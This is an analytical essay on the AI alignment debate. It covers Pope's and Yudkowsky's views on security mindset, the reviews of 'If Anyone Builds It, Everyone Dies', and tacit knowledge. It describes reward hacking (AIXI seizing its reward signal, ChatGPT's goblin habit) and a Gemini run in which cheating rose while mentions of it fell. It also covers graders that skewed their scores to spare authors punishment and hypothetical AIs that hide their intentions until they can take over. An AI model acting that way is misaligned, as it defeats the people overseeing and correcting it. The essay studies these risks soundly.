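Pope's main argument is that training an AI involves no adversary. A security defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. If a training method gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time, using it does not make it less reliable, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to get round it. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution, and adds that developers could get closer still by training several models and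 having them check one another.

If three models each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about three in 10,000. But this is the same hope that Amber placed in her seven keys. If the method fails because its designers have misunderstood something, all three models will probably fail together, and the chance stays close to 1 per cent.

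Pope's favourite counterexample is raising children. He imagines a parenting book that promises to prove that your children will have exactly the goals you intend, and thinks such a book would be terrible. Yet childhood is the only process we know of that has given a powerful general intelligence decent values. Even decent people's values can be broken, since enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make anyone act badly, but people try to avoid being tortured into acting badly. Pope thinks an AI could likewise be safe if it avoided situations that would corrupt it.

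One reader, who lived with three small children, told Pope to look into childproofing. A parent who locks up the bleach is asking how things could go wrong, even though the toddler is not an enemy. The reader admitted that childproofing has little to do with values. A more relevant reply about values is that children inherit a disposition to learn from their parents in particular ways, and developers have to give an AI something equivalent by other means.

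### Whether anything is thinking back

The same reader said that a problem is one of security, rather than ordinary software engineering, when the system is "thinking back". An AI might look for weaknesses in its design, unlike a bridge, because people build AIs to think.

Pope answered that the laws governing training do not reason against the people doing it. He agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that anyone facing one would need a security mindset. His original post had already conceded that a bad enough failure would create a hostile intelligence, and that users attack chatbots all the time. But he denied that a possible future enemy makes today's work adversarial.

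The reader accepted that training is not trying to deceive anyone, but thought this mattered less than Pope did. Developers choose what to reward and what data to use before the AI exists, and those choices largely determine whether it will be hostile. Similarly, a careless hiring procedure may put a thief in charge of a company's money, even though the procedure itself has no intentions.

By the end, Pope and the reader agreed about when there is an adversary but disagreed about how easily training produces one, a question that analogies to computer security and parenting can't settle. The reader thought most combinations of reward and data would miss the narrow target of a safe AI, while Pope thought developers had made enormous progress towards hitting it.

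Security experts do not all draw the same lesson either. *Security Mindset* is an essay on what alignment researchers could learn from software failures, by someone who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000. Its first lesson is that alignment, like security, will not happen by accident. But in a later discussion under the heading *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, the same person called alignment "oblique or orthogonal" to software security in many ways, and could imagine people solving alignment before software security.

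### Yudkowsky's own version

Yudkowsky had already agreed with much of this. According to Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset, the first aim is to avoid having an adversary at all, because nobody should expect to outwit something far more intelligent. Putting the AI in a concrete bunker lined with explosives may be a sensible precaution, but only as a backup to building an AI that does not want to hurt anyone.

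Yudkowsky proposes testing for this by asking whether the AI would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, then it is already searching for a way to do harm, and its developers are relying on the search to fail. He regards that as a bug even if they are sure it will fail. Similarly, NASA would not accept software that crashes when seven planets line up, however rarely they do.

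Pope also wants methods that never create a hostile intelligence, and notes that Yudkowsky does too but thinks it much harder. So the likeness to security has to lie somewhere other than in the presence of an enemy. Yudkowsky finds it in what a strong search does to a design. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up. A cryptographer needs a design *d* that survives every attack *a* an opponent could think of:

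there is a d such that, for every a, d survives a

Anyone who tells a powerful optimizer to maximise some measure *M*, expecting a good result *g*, is making a similar claim about every possible result *x* within the optimizer's reach:

M(g) ≥ M(x) for every x

A single exception is enough to make the claim false, and a strong search is likely to find it.

For example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Science helps with compression, since a law of nature can replace a long table of observations. But an AI could do much better by building a device that encrypts an endless string of zeros and later reveals the key. The data look like random noise, which nobody can compress, until the key reduces them to almost nothing. The AI has then made an enormous improvement in compression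 without learning anything. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber did not look hard for the best way to score well, because he already liked science and art.

Another case is AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter that would need unlimited computing power. It maximises a reward signal, which Hutter imagined its makers would control. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the signal. This behaviour would follow from AIXI's mathematical definition, not from a malfunction.

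### Whether Pope's objection reaches it

A commenter on Yudkowsky's page argued that it conflates two worries. The first is that people will optimize a system for some measure and be unhappy with the result when it succeeds. The second is that they will optimize for one thing and get an AI with a different goal. The commenter thought it quite defensible to assume that a maximizer might maximize very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent might produce a malicious superintelligence. The commenter found little defence of the second assumption on the page.

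Yudkowsky replied that the second outcome usually happens by default, as it did when natural selection produced humans. He thought the resemblance to cryptography was closest here, because an advanced system with the wrong goals may pretend to have the right ones.

Pope's objection has little force against the first worry, which doesn't depend on there being an enemy. It does apply to the second, because Pope denies that training normally produces an agent that strives for whatever the training measured. He compares language models to water, which reduces its gravitational energy by flowing downhill but never digs out a lake bed to reduce it further. In the same way, he says, language models predict text without wanting to predict it. He also rejects the comparison between training and natural selection, because natural selection shaped how people learn only indirectly, through their genes,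 whereas developers adjust the network itself.

But training is itself a search for network settings that score well on some measure, whatever the trained model's goals are. The search can find a flaw in the measure even if the model has no information about it.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

This happened at OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT used to let users choose its personality. One personality, called Nerdy, had instructions to use playful language. During training, OpenAI rewarded answers that suited this personality.

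In November 2025, after the release of the model GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that when staff checked its verbal habits, its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The goblins kept multiplying. By the time of GPT-5.4, Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The ratio of mentions per response was therefore

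(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other.

The company compared answers to the same problems with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant for a playful style scored the answers with the creatures higher. Nobody had intended this. The designers wanted playfulness, but training increased whatever the reward favoured, which included goblins.

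OpenAI gave the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's own answers then became examples for later training, which probably strengthened the habit. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which also tended to mention goblins, so developers added an instruction to OpenAI's coding tool to suppress them.

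A pessimist could point out that a small flaw in one reward affected the model's behaviour outside the setting where the developers applied that reward, and that they took months to trace the flaw. Pope could reply that the harm was trivial, and that people noticed the problem and dealt with it through ordinary engineering. The search for high-scoring behaviour was also much weaker than the one Yudkowsky imagines in Schmidhuber's case. Training can reinforce mentions of goblins only after the model has happened to produce one, so it tends to find flaws close to what the model already does. An AI that planned how to get the highest score could go straight to a flaw that had never come up.

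A second case involves cheating. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, part of which Cheng quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run that acted directly on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Afterwards, the model wrote about cheating less but did not cheat less. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common, while features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

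If those features are a reasonable measure of the amount of cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often as before.

This was a small run that Google did not use for any product. Nothing in the figures suggests that the model planned to hide anything, but it still became harder to monitor, as it would have if it had planned to. A developer who asked beforehand how a model might respond to pressure on its reasoning could well have predicted this without imagining an attacker.

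### Training that did what people wanted

In Pope's examples, models learn the intended rule even though the training data also fits another. In the exchange about "thinking back", he cited experiments on RoBERTa, an early language model. Suppose researchers take a model already trained on general text and train it further to pick out sentences whose main verb ends in "-ing", but every such sentence in the new data also contains the word "the". The model can score perfectly by learning either rule. Models first trained on little text tended to learn the shallow rule about "the", while those first trained on far more text often learned the grammatical one.

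Pope thinks most progress on alignment has come about this way. A model that has read a great deal has a good idea of what people are likely to mean, so it fills gaps in their instructions sensibly.

More recently, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traced where Gemini models get their safety-related behaviour. Most of it seems to come from reading text and then imitating chosen examples of good answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers, who warned that it might not hold for other models. The result fits Pope's view fairly well, since showing a model good behaviour seems to have had much of the intended effect, but it does not show how the models would behave with far more power.

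Somebody who thinks RoBERTa is typical will expect better models to understand instructions better and therefore be safer, while somebody who thinks the goblins are typical will expect stronger training to find more flaws in whatever the developers measure. Both kinds of case are real, and collecting examples alone can't show how common each is.

### Noticing only the failures

A collection of examples may also be biased towards failures. The pseudonymous writer lc complains about this in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a post about computer security. Nobody notices when a large company is not attacked. People forget within a few years that an expert warned of a danger that never materialised, but they remember when an expert dismissed one that did. Experts therefore have an incentive to list everything that could go wrong and take credit for whatever does.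 The post says alignment researchers seem extremely sincere, but sincere people can be biased in this way too.

The effect could be large. Suppose that developers do 1,000 training runs and ten go wrong in an interesting way. People write up all ten failures but only one in a hundred of the successes. A reader then sees ten failures and about ten successes, and may think that training goes wrong half the time when the true figure is 1 per cent.

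Some alignment researchers worry about "optimization demons", patterns that persist by exploiting a flaw in a search. Critics of the pessimists often cite what happened after one person built a toy example in which gradient descent produced such a pattern. Pope reports that somebody else increased the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, making the example slightly more like a real network, and got a very different result, which weakly suggested that demons become less common. One critic complained that hardly anybody shared this second result.

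The bias is a good reason to distrust an impression formed from anecdotes. But as another reader pointed out, an argument can be sound whatever the habits of the people who repeat it, so the bias is a poor reason to reject one. A low failure rate is also not very reassuring if the pessimists are right that a single failure would be catastrophic.

### Demanding a working attack

Security researchers have a rude saying for people who only talk about flaws, roughly "show a proof of concept or get out". A *proof of concept* is a working demonstration of an attack. The pseudonymous writer illustrates its value with an imaginary conversation at a party in the 1980s. A guest warns someone who has written a network program that an attacker might be able to overwrite its memory. They settle on a defence, but neither understands how such an attack would work, and the attack they guard against is normally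 impossible.

In a second version, the programmer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, finds that his first idea was wrong, and comes back with a more serious attack. He can send a password that is too long, overwrite the address of the code the program will run next, and so take over the machine. They agree on a defence, and although a clever attacker will eventually get round it, they have at least been discussing a real attack.

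Yudkowsky accepts a version of this standard. Arbital recommends asking self-described AI safety experts which flaws they have found in other people's proposals, preferably in a field where a flaw is "decisively demonstrable". Hay's point about AIXI passes this test because anyone can check it against the mathematics.

Pope thinks the comparison with security fails because people can see whether a hacker has got into a computer, but alignment researchers often can't agree whether a proposal has failed. For example, in 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested building AIs that would learn to recognise human happiness and be rewarded for it. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiling faces. Pope also doubts the plan would work, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky's objection refutes it, because the objection assumes that a trained AI will seek to maximise its reward.

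A comment under the post on security culture ranks possible proofs of concept for claims about future AI. The best would be misalignment in a real product, followed by a failure produced with standard tools, and then by one that needs artificial conditions to imitate a more capable system. The goblins and Google's training run would rank high as demonstrations that optimization exploits a flawed measure, but they do not demonstrate that AI will act against people. To demonstrate that, researchers would need to train a model by ordinary methods and show that it has a lasting goal nobody gave it, behaves well while people can correct it, and acts against them once it has good reason to think they can't. They could do this in a sealed test with a model too weak to do much damage. Shah thought that earlier experiments, in which models learned the wrong goal, were fairly weak proofs of concept.

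Pessimists welcome such experiments but think it is unsafe to wait for a conclusive one. Fully demonstrating that an AI can kill everyone would require letting it do so. A weaker system's failures may be harmless only because it is weak, just as an angry kitten can't do the harm an angry tiger might. An AI capable enough to be dangerous might also recognise that it is being tested and behave safely during the test.

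Security experts, too, sometimes act before anyone has demonstrated an attack. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has fixed crashes as security flaws because it presumed that somebody could exploit some of them with enough effort. Cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on protecting codes from quantum computers, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 and 5. But Mozilla could draw on thousands of earlier attacks that began with similar crashes, and the cryptographers had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer would break their codes. The pessimists have no such record or proof for an AI that turns on its makers.

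How much evidence pessimists need depends on what they claim. One reader distinguished between saying that a program has a particular flaw and being 99.99999 per cent sure that it has no serious flaw. Someone who makes the first claim can fairly be asked to demonstrate the flaw, but it is reasonable to doubt the second claim without being able to identify one. A company that wants to build superhuman AI and says it will be safe is in much the same position as someone making the second claim, so pessimists can demand evidence from it without having any of their own. But when they say that such an AI will almost certainly kill everyone, they are making a confident claim too, and doubts about the company's evidence are not enough to support it.

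## The 2025 book for general readers and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares argued at length for that confident claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They wrote it for people who had never followed the debate and who presumably lacked whatever skill lies behind the pessimists' views. In *Resources for Introduction*, part of a large online supplement, they write that they meant the book to stand on its own and cover "the entire core argument". If they succeeded, the core argument includes nothing that only a skilled person can see.

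A book like this can persuade readers, enable them to restate its case accurately whether or not they accept it, or give them the skill to find the flaw in a plan for safe AI that nobody has discussed with them. The first two don't require each other, since an expert witness may persuade a juror who could not repeat the reasoning, and a historian can explain the theory of the four humours without believing it.

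### How the argument runs

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* describes the book's three parts as a logical case, a story about an AI takeover and a section on what to do. The logical case begins with the power that intelligence gave humans and the prospect of machines more intelligent than us. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that companies grow AI systems instead of crafting them, that training will give these systems goals nobody intended, that such goals leave no room for people, and that people would lose a fight against the systems. The story follows an AI called Sable. The last part explains why they expect attempts at alignment to fail and calls for a worldwide halt.

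The book relies heavily on parables and historical comparisons. Its fifth chapter says that an AI with strange purposes would no more happen to create a future full of flourishing people than we would happen to put a prime number of stones in every house. In another parable, people climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is.

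The book's central argument is that AI will eventually become far more capable than people, and that it will end up with goals nobody chose because developers grow it by a process they don't understand. Almost any such goals would give it reason to take the resources people live on and to remove anyone who might switch it off, and it would succeed. Developers would have to prevent this before the AI could kill everyone, without being able to test their methods in the conditions that matter, and they know far too little to get it right the first time. The book concludes that if anyone builds such an AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

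The forecaster Peter Wildeford published a similar outline in his review of the book. Max Harms of MIRI quoted the outline with approval in *Contra Collier on IABIED* and used it to check what the argument depends on. But Wildeford wrote that near-certain extinction follows from four of the outline's earlier points "and maybe other reasons", so he was not sure he had found everything that supported that conclusion.

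The five sentences include every main step but leave out the support for phrases such as "almost any" and "far too little". The book supports these with examples and answers to objections. The fifth chapter, for instance, addresses the hopes that an AI might find humans useful, trade with them, keep them as pets or not care enough to kill them. None of this is tacit, because a longer summary could include it all. If a reader takes it all in and still isn't nearly certain, either the authors are overconfident or their certainty comes from something they did not manage to put in the book.

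### Getting it right the first time

The supplement has a page on the tenth chapter, "A Cursed Problem", about what makes an engineering problem hard. The book's comparisons include space probes and nuclear reactors. Wildeford's summary adds that getting an AI's values right at the first attempt is like coaching a high-school student to protect a computer from the National Security Agency on his first try. In this comparison, security is an example of a hard problem, whereas in the dialogues about Amber and Coral it was also a rare way of thinking.

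In the supplement's section "A Closer Look at Before and After", Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think there is only one real attempt. *Before*, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. *After*, it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align it before, and the alignment has to last into the after. They compare this to testing a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still beat him up.

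They accept that researchers could study an AI's thoughts, or try to convince it that it had a real chance to take over. But they argue that applying the results to a later, smarter AI would require a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and that nobody could safely test that theory. They grant that engineers who understand very well what they are doing sometimes succeed on the first try. This is an ordinary argument that a reader can follow and dispute.

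### What the supplement asks of readers

Another page of the supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, discusses why experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 per cent, while Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng think the danger is far smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this disagreement as a sign of an immature field. They ask readers to imagine physicists who can grow nuclear bombs without understanding them and argue about the basic principles while the explosions get bigger.

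They tell readers to compare the arguments, since "the quality of argumentation mostly speaks for itself", and to treat explanations of the disagreement as an afterthought. They do not attribute the disagreement to a skill that the optimists lack. Yudkowsky gave Englander a very different answer, that the optimists see less clearly. They concede that the disagreement does not establish their thesis, because an immature field could also be too pessimistic.

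One passage in the book comes closer to an appeal to trained judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the optimists sound like alchemists announcing grand principles, not like engineers who respect a problem and know what they are doing. Somebody who has worked with good engineers might hear the difference. In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier replies that real alchemists wrote painfully specific instructions, and that Isaac Newton sounds much the same on alchemy as on physics.

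### Steps that reviewers could not find

Collier's main complaint is that the book does not argue for fast takeoff, a sudden jump in AI ability that earlier versions of MIRI's case relied on. She found two sentences about it in the introduction. She thinks the book's case depends on it, because if AI improves continuously, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. In response to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff.

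Harms agreed with Yudkowsky. He found no point in Wildeford's outline that requires fast takeoff, and noted that the AI in the story cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. People know a lot about spacecraft, but they may get only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because a miss would kill everyone. Similarly, he expected Yudkowsky to call present alignment research insufficient, not irrelevant as Collier had suggested.

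Harms is right that there can be a first critical attempt without a sudden jump. But slow progress would give people more time to prepare and better systems to practise on, so the attempt would be more likely to succeed. Fast takeoff is therefore not a separate premise, but it would make the premise that developers will fail more plausible.

Collier also noticed that the reasons had changed while the conclusion stayed the same. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that people would write AI by hand, and expected its values to go wrong as it rapidly improved itself. Now the authors say that its values will be alien because developers grow it. Both reasons may be good, and Bensinger says that pessimists draw on many lines of evidence. But in that case, a critic who refutes the reason in the book has not refuted the view, and it would help to know what evidence or argument would refute it.

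Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have made a coherent argument elsewhere, though she disagrees with it, and she refers curious readers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts. She could evidently understand the case from written material without being persuaded by it.

Another reviewer thought the book lacked an argument that a capable AI must come to want things. In a later repost of the review, *Book Review*, on the newsletter Changing Lanes, the reviewer reported new evidence from Anthropic that this might be starting to happen. AI models grading transcripts for Anthropic gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3 per cent of the time when told that a positive grade would.

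The models seem to have cared about something other than grading accurately. If so, they wanted to spare somebody punishment, a very human wish that they could have picked up from human writing. This fits Collier's observation that the motives behind AI misbehaviour have so far not been particularly alien. The result is better evidence that AI will have goals of its own than that those goals will be strange.

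### What the comparisons can prove

Several reviewers objected to the book's reliance on comparisons and stories. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the book "a daisy chain of thought experiments" with unexamined premises, and The Spectator's reviewer thought the argument urgent but not well developed. Yudkowsky and Soares list disasters that people played down, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) pointed out that many predicted disasters never happened, including Yudkowsky's own forecast that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

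Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, made a similar objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never the reactors and spacecraft that worked. Barak accepted that focusing on failures makes sense if there is a single threshold beyond which any failure is final.

Even then, a reader's confidence should depend on the successes too. If nine in ten first attempts at very hard engineering problems succeeded, and building superintelligence were a typical case, there would be a 10 per cent chance of extinction. That would be a good reason to stop, but it is far from the near-certainty in the book's title. To justify near-certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that superintelligence is much harder than the typical case, which they cannot do by listing accidents.

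### Barak and the gap between before and after

Barak liked the book's honesty and found most of the writing clear. He disagreed mainly with a step that the authors do state clearly, the sharp division between before and after. He expects AI abilities to grow continuously, and different abilities to pass human level at different times. He thinks an AI that was going to turn on people would probably cause smaller accidents first, which people could learn from.

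Yudkowsky replied in the comments that even if progress is continuous, there is still a gap between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill the people who would have learned. He called this point an "antimeme", an idea that is hard to pass on. He knew of no wording that would keep some audiences from mistaking it for a claim about sudden takeoff or a single dominant AI.

This applies the defence from tacit understanding to a single sentence, but the replies beneath it count against the defence. One participant restated Yudkowsky's point correctly and still disagreed. He granted that the two situations differ but thought they might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another, who took Yudkowsky's side, found it hard to say more than that the situations were obviously different, and wondered whether the dispute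 came down to intuition. But he did give the reason that an AI able to take over has an incentive to betray its makers, while a weaker one mostly doesn't.

A later comment made the disagreement more precise with an example in which AI ability rises smoothly from 0 to 100. Developers can catch an AI that plots against them only if its ability is below 40, and no AI can take over until its ability reaches 70. Developers will see no plotting between 40 and 70, whether they have stopped it or the AIs are hiding it. Even though ability never jumps, they still have to rely on methods they tested only below 40.

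Barak thought it very unlikely that AIs would hide their intentions perfectly while they were still making mistakes at other tasks. If an AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of hiding its intentions on any one occasion, and gets 10,000 independent occasions, the chance that it never slips is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. But the occasions may not be independent, any more than the thefts of Amber's seven keys were. As another participant suggested, an AI might decide once, in a short thought that its monitors miss, not to think about taking over until it can win. The 10,000 occasions would then be more like one.

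When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations, one person suggested near-zero failure rates on safety tests that models are capable of passing, or a complete human understanding of a small version of GPT-2. Either would substantially change this person's expectations, but probably not their overall view. Both sides could therefore name relevant evidence, though they disagreed about how much it should count.

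Other reviewers had similar doubts about steps they had understood. Jakub Kraus, in Lawfare, thought the thesis depended on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. He was not persuaded, because he expects many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence.

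### MacAskill and the missing certainty

In a short critical review, the philosopher William MacAskill also disputed the step about the first attempt. One of his main arguments was that developers can test models in a wide variety of environments. Bensinger answered in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill responded that he had not expected to find the book's arguments convincing, but that they were worse than he had expected. He asked how pessimists could go from claiming that present work is insufficient to being so confident that nothing people do now will be enough, even with help from AI and extra time, and said he could not find an argument for that confidence.

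This is partly a complaint about a missing step, the same gap that the words "strong default" left in Bensinger's premises. Even sympathetic reviewers did not fully accept the claim in the book's title. According to Collier, Scott Alexander recommended the book to general readers but was much less certain than its authors about the main premise, so he was disputing a step that the book had stated. Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, called it the final form of Yudkowsky's explanations for new audiences, but would add the word "probably" before "dies". Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, commented on *The title is reasonable* that the book's authors were overconfident and that their claim was "very hard to justify".

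Bensinger told Shlegeris that agreement on practical questions, such as whether the situation is crazy and whether governments should monitor computing power, mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or higher. Shlegeris agreed that these much weaker claims were the main ones that matter for decisions, but said the authors had chosen to emphasise a stronger claim and had failed to justify it. If Bensinger is right about MIRI's priorities, the pessimists need to appeal to tacit understanding mainly to defend the part of their view that matters least to policy. However, MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent, and he did not think a worldwide halt was the only measure worth pursuing.

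### Persuading, restating and acquiring the skill

The book persuaded some readers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, the blogger cipher, who had complained of simplistic arguments after reading 49 of the book's 233 pages, reported a change of mind. The book also sold well. Zvi reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it had reached eighth in nonfiction on Apple Books and averaged 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon, though people who buy a book with this title may already be inclined to agree with it.

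Others were still disappointed. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (February 2026) says the book lacks a hoped-for detailed account of how modern AI works and why current attempts at safety will probably fail.

There is good evidence that the book enabled people to restate the case. Wildeford disagreed with parts of the book but restated its case well enough for Harms to use his version. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* reports that the book mostly provided the simple, clear argument its writer had wanted, because Yudkowsky's thoughts on AI are scattered through well over a million words of essays. Wildeford already knew the subject, so his success is little evidence of what a complete newcomer could do.

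Misreading also happened in the other direction. Bensinger took MacAskill to be fairly relaxed about AI and willing to let companies race ahead. MacAskill said he did not believe this, and Shlegeris called the description a ridiculous straw man. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, but thought the review was easy to misread. Shlegeris added that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as a promise that some plan Y will make it fine. Since intelligent people on both sides misread each other, we can explain why Collier or Barak misread Yudkowsky without supposing that one side lacks a special skill.

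*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, an essay for people in the field, recommends that readers understand why they think AI is dangerous well enough to reconstruct the argument from scratch, without relying on anyone's authority. This is harder than restating the argument, but a person could do it and still miss the flaw in an unfamiliar plan.

None of the reviewers reported whether the book had made them better at finding such flaws, and neither sales nor changes of mind can show it. This would be easy to test with the supplement, which contains a long list of hopeful proposals with the authors' answers. Somebody could hide the answers and ask people who have and haven't read the book to write their own. Judges could then compare the answers without knowing which group had written them. Some of the judges would have to be people who disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares, or the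 test would only measure how well readers had learned to sound like them.

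## Whether the defence is special pleading

If the book does not teach the skill, its readers have to decide how much credit to give a skill they lack. Critics can reply that the pessimist wants credit on terms he would refuse to anyone else. He tells optimists to describe their plans concretely enough for others to attack, but when they ask the same of his near-certainty, he says he cannot put its real source into words. If they are still unpersuaded, he concludes that they lack the skill. Their disagreement therefore never counts against him, and anyone could protect any belief in the same way.

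In his logged discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky complained that optimists about AI never get concrete, and suggested that he might be one of the last people who knew how to. His model was Feynman, who once asked a class discussing "essential objects" whether a brick was one, and found that everybody in the room had a different idea of what that would mean. Yet Yudkowsky had told Ngo that trying to convey the real source of his own knowledge felt doomed. When Ngo asked for successful predictions, Yudkowsky attributed the request to a confusion, saying that Ngo had been "raised to believe" that powerful theories must meet certain standards.

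Ngo comes closest to accusing Yudkowsky of special pleading. He replied that Yudkowsky was attributing too simple a mistake to him. He wanted predictions because they help to separate real explanations from what he called "post-hoc confabulations". He did not accuse Yudkowsky of bad faith, and he accepted that consequentialism was hard to explain.

Other critics have made parts of the charge. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that premises were missing, and Englander asked why the views of well-informed optimists should count for so little. The reader of Shimi's essay who heard only "Trust me" in the debates was making the whole charge.

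### How much the pessimists exempt

Special pleading requires an unjustified exemption, and most of the published case does not rely on any exemption. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave a probability for each premise and reasons that Carlsmith could dispute one at a time.

Soares argued that the power of a thinking system probably grows in jumps. Somebody who gets 90 per cent of the way to designing a working nanomachine does not get a machine with 90 per cent of the effect. Carlsmith was not sure, since word processors improved steadily. There is a sharp line between flying and not flying, he granted, but the first planes that crossed it were very bad. Soares also said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds, and Carlsmith found this example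 more convincing. Soares was explaining an intuition about the quality of thinking, and Carlsmith, who doubted it, could accept one of his illustrations and question the other.

Yudkowsky can also point out that he sometimes meets his own demand for concreteness. He told Shah to picture a superintelligence sending megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators that lay trillions of atoms in place. The example makes it obvious that such a system would be powerful and that no human could check what the instructions were for.

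The pessimists exempt two things from the demand for explicit premises. One is the last step of their argument, from serious danger to near-certainty. The other is their practice of giving less weight to informed people who don't take that step. Their best answer to the charge of special pleading is that other fields accept knowledge that nobody can fully state, and nobody brings the charge against them.

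### The laser that nobody could build from an article

A good example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, and its inventors had built it despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly work. A journal rejected their first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting. Other laboratories soon wanted the laser, and *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes how seven in Britain set about building one.

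Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls and staff who moved from places that already had one working. Even then, the first attempts often failed. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work or find out why, and gave up.

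Collins later explained part of the trouble in an interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) would be too high for the laser to fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor mounted close to the electrode on a metal frame, and would have copied the frame without needing to know why it mattered.

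The delay was longer for measurements of sapphire. Physicists in Russia had measured its quality factor, which is higher the more slowly a vibrating piece loses energy. Western laboratories did not successfully repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge. Anyone who had concluded after ten years that the Russians were wrong would have been mistaken.

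These cases support the pessimists by showing that competent people can read everything available on a subject and still lack what they need, and that their failure may be poor evidence against the people they are trying to learn from. Collins goes further and argues that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate. Even a pupil solving an equation has to know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, and no list of such rules could be complete.

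But if all knowledge is partly tacit, the optimists' knowledge is too, so tacitness cannot be the relevant difference between the two sides. Trusting the Canadians was justified because their laser worked, and even a visitor who understood nothing about electrical discharges could see that it did. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors have done the thing, but never enough to let anyone else do it. The pessimists also ask to be excused from fully explaining their method, but they have no equivalent of a working laser.

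Experts can also be wrong about what their own skill consists of. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found this impossibly difficult. A third made its electrodes roughly, with templates and a file, and an American one used aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Yudkowsky may similarly have a real skill and be wrong about which of his beliefs it depends on. A reader can accept that he is good at finding flaws without accepting his explanation of why, or everything he concludes.

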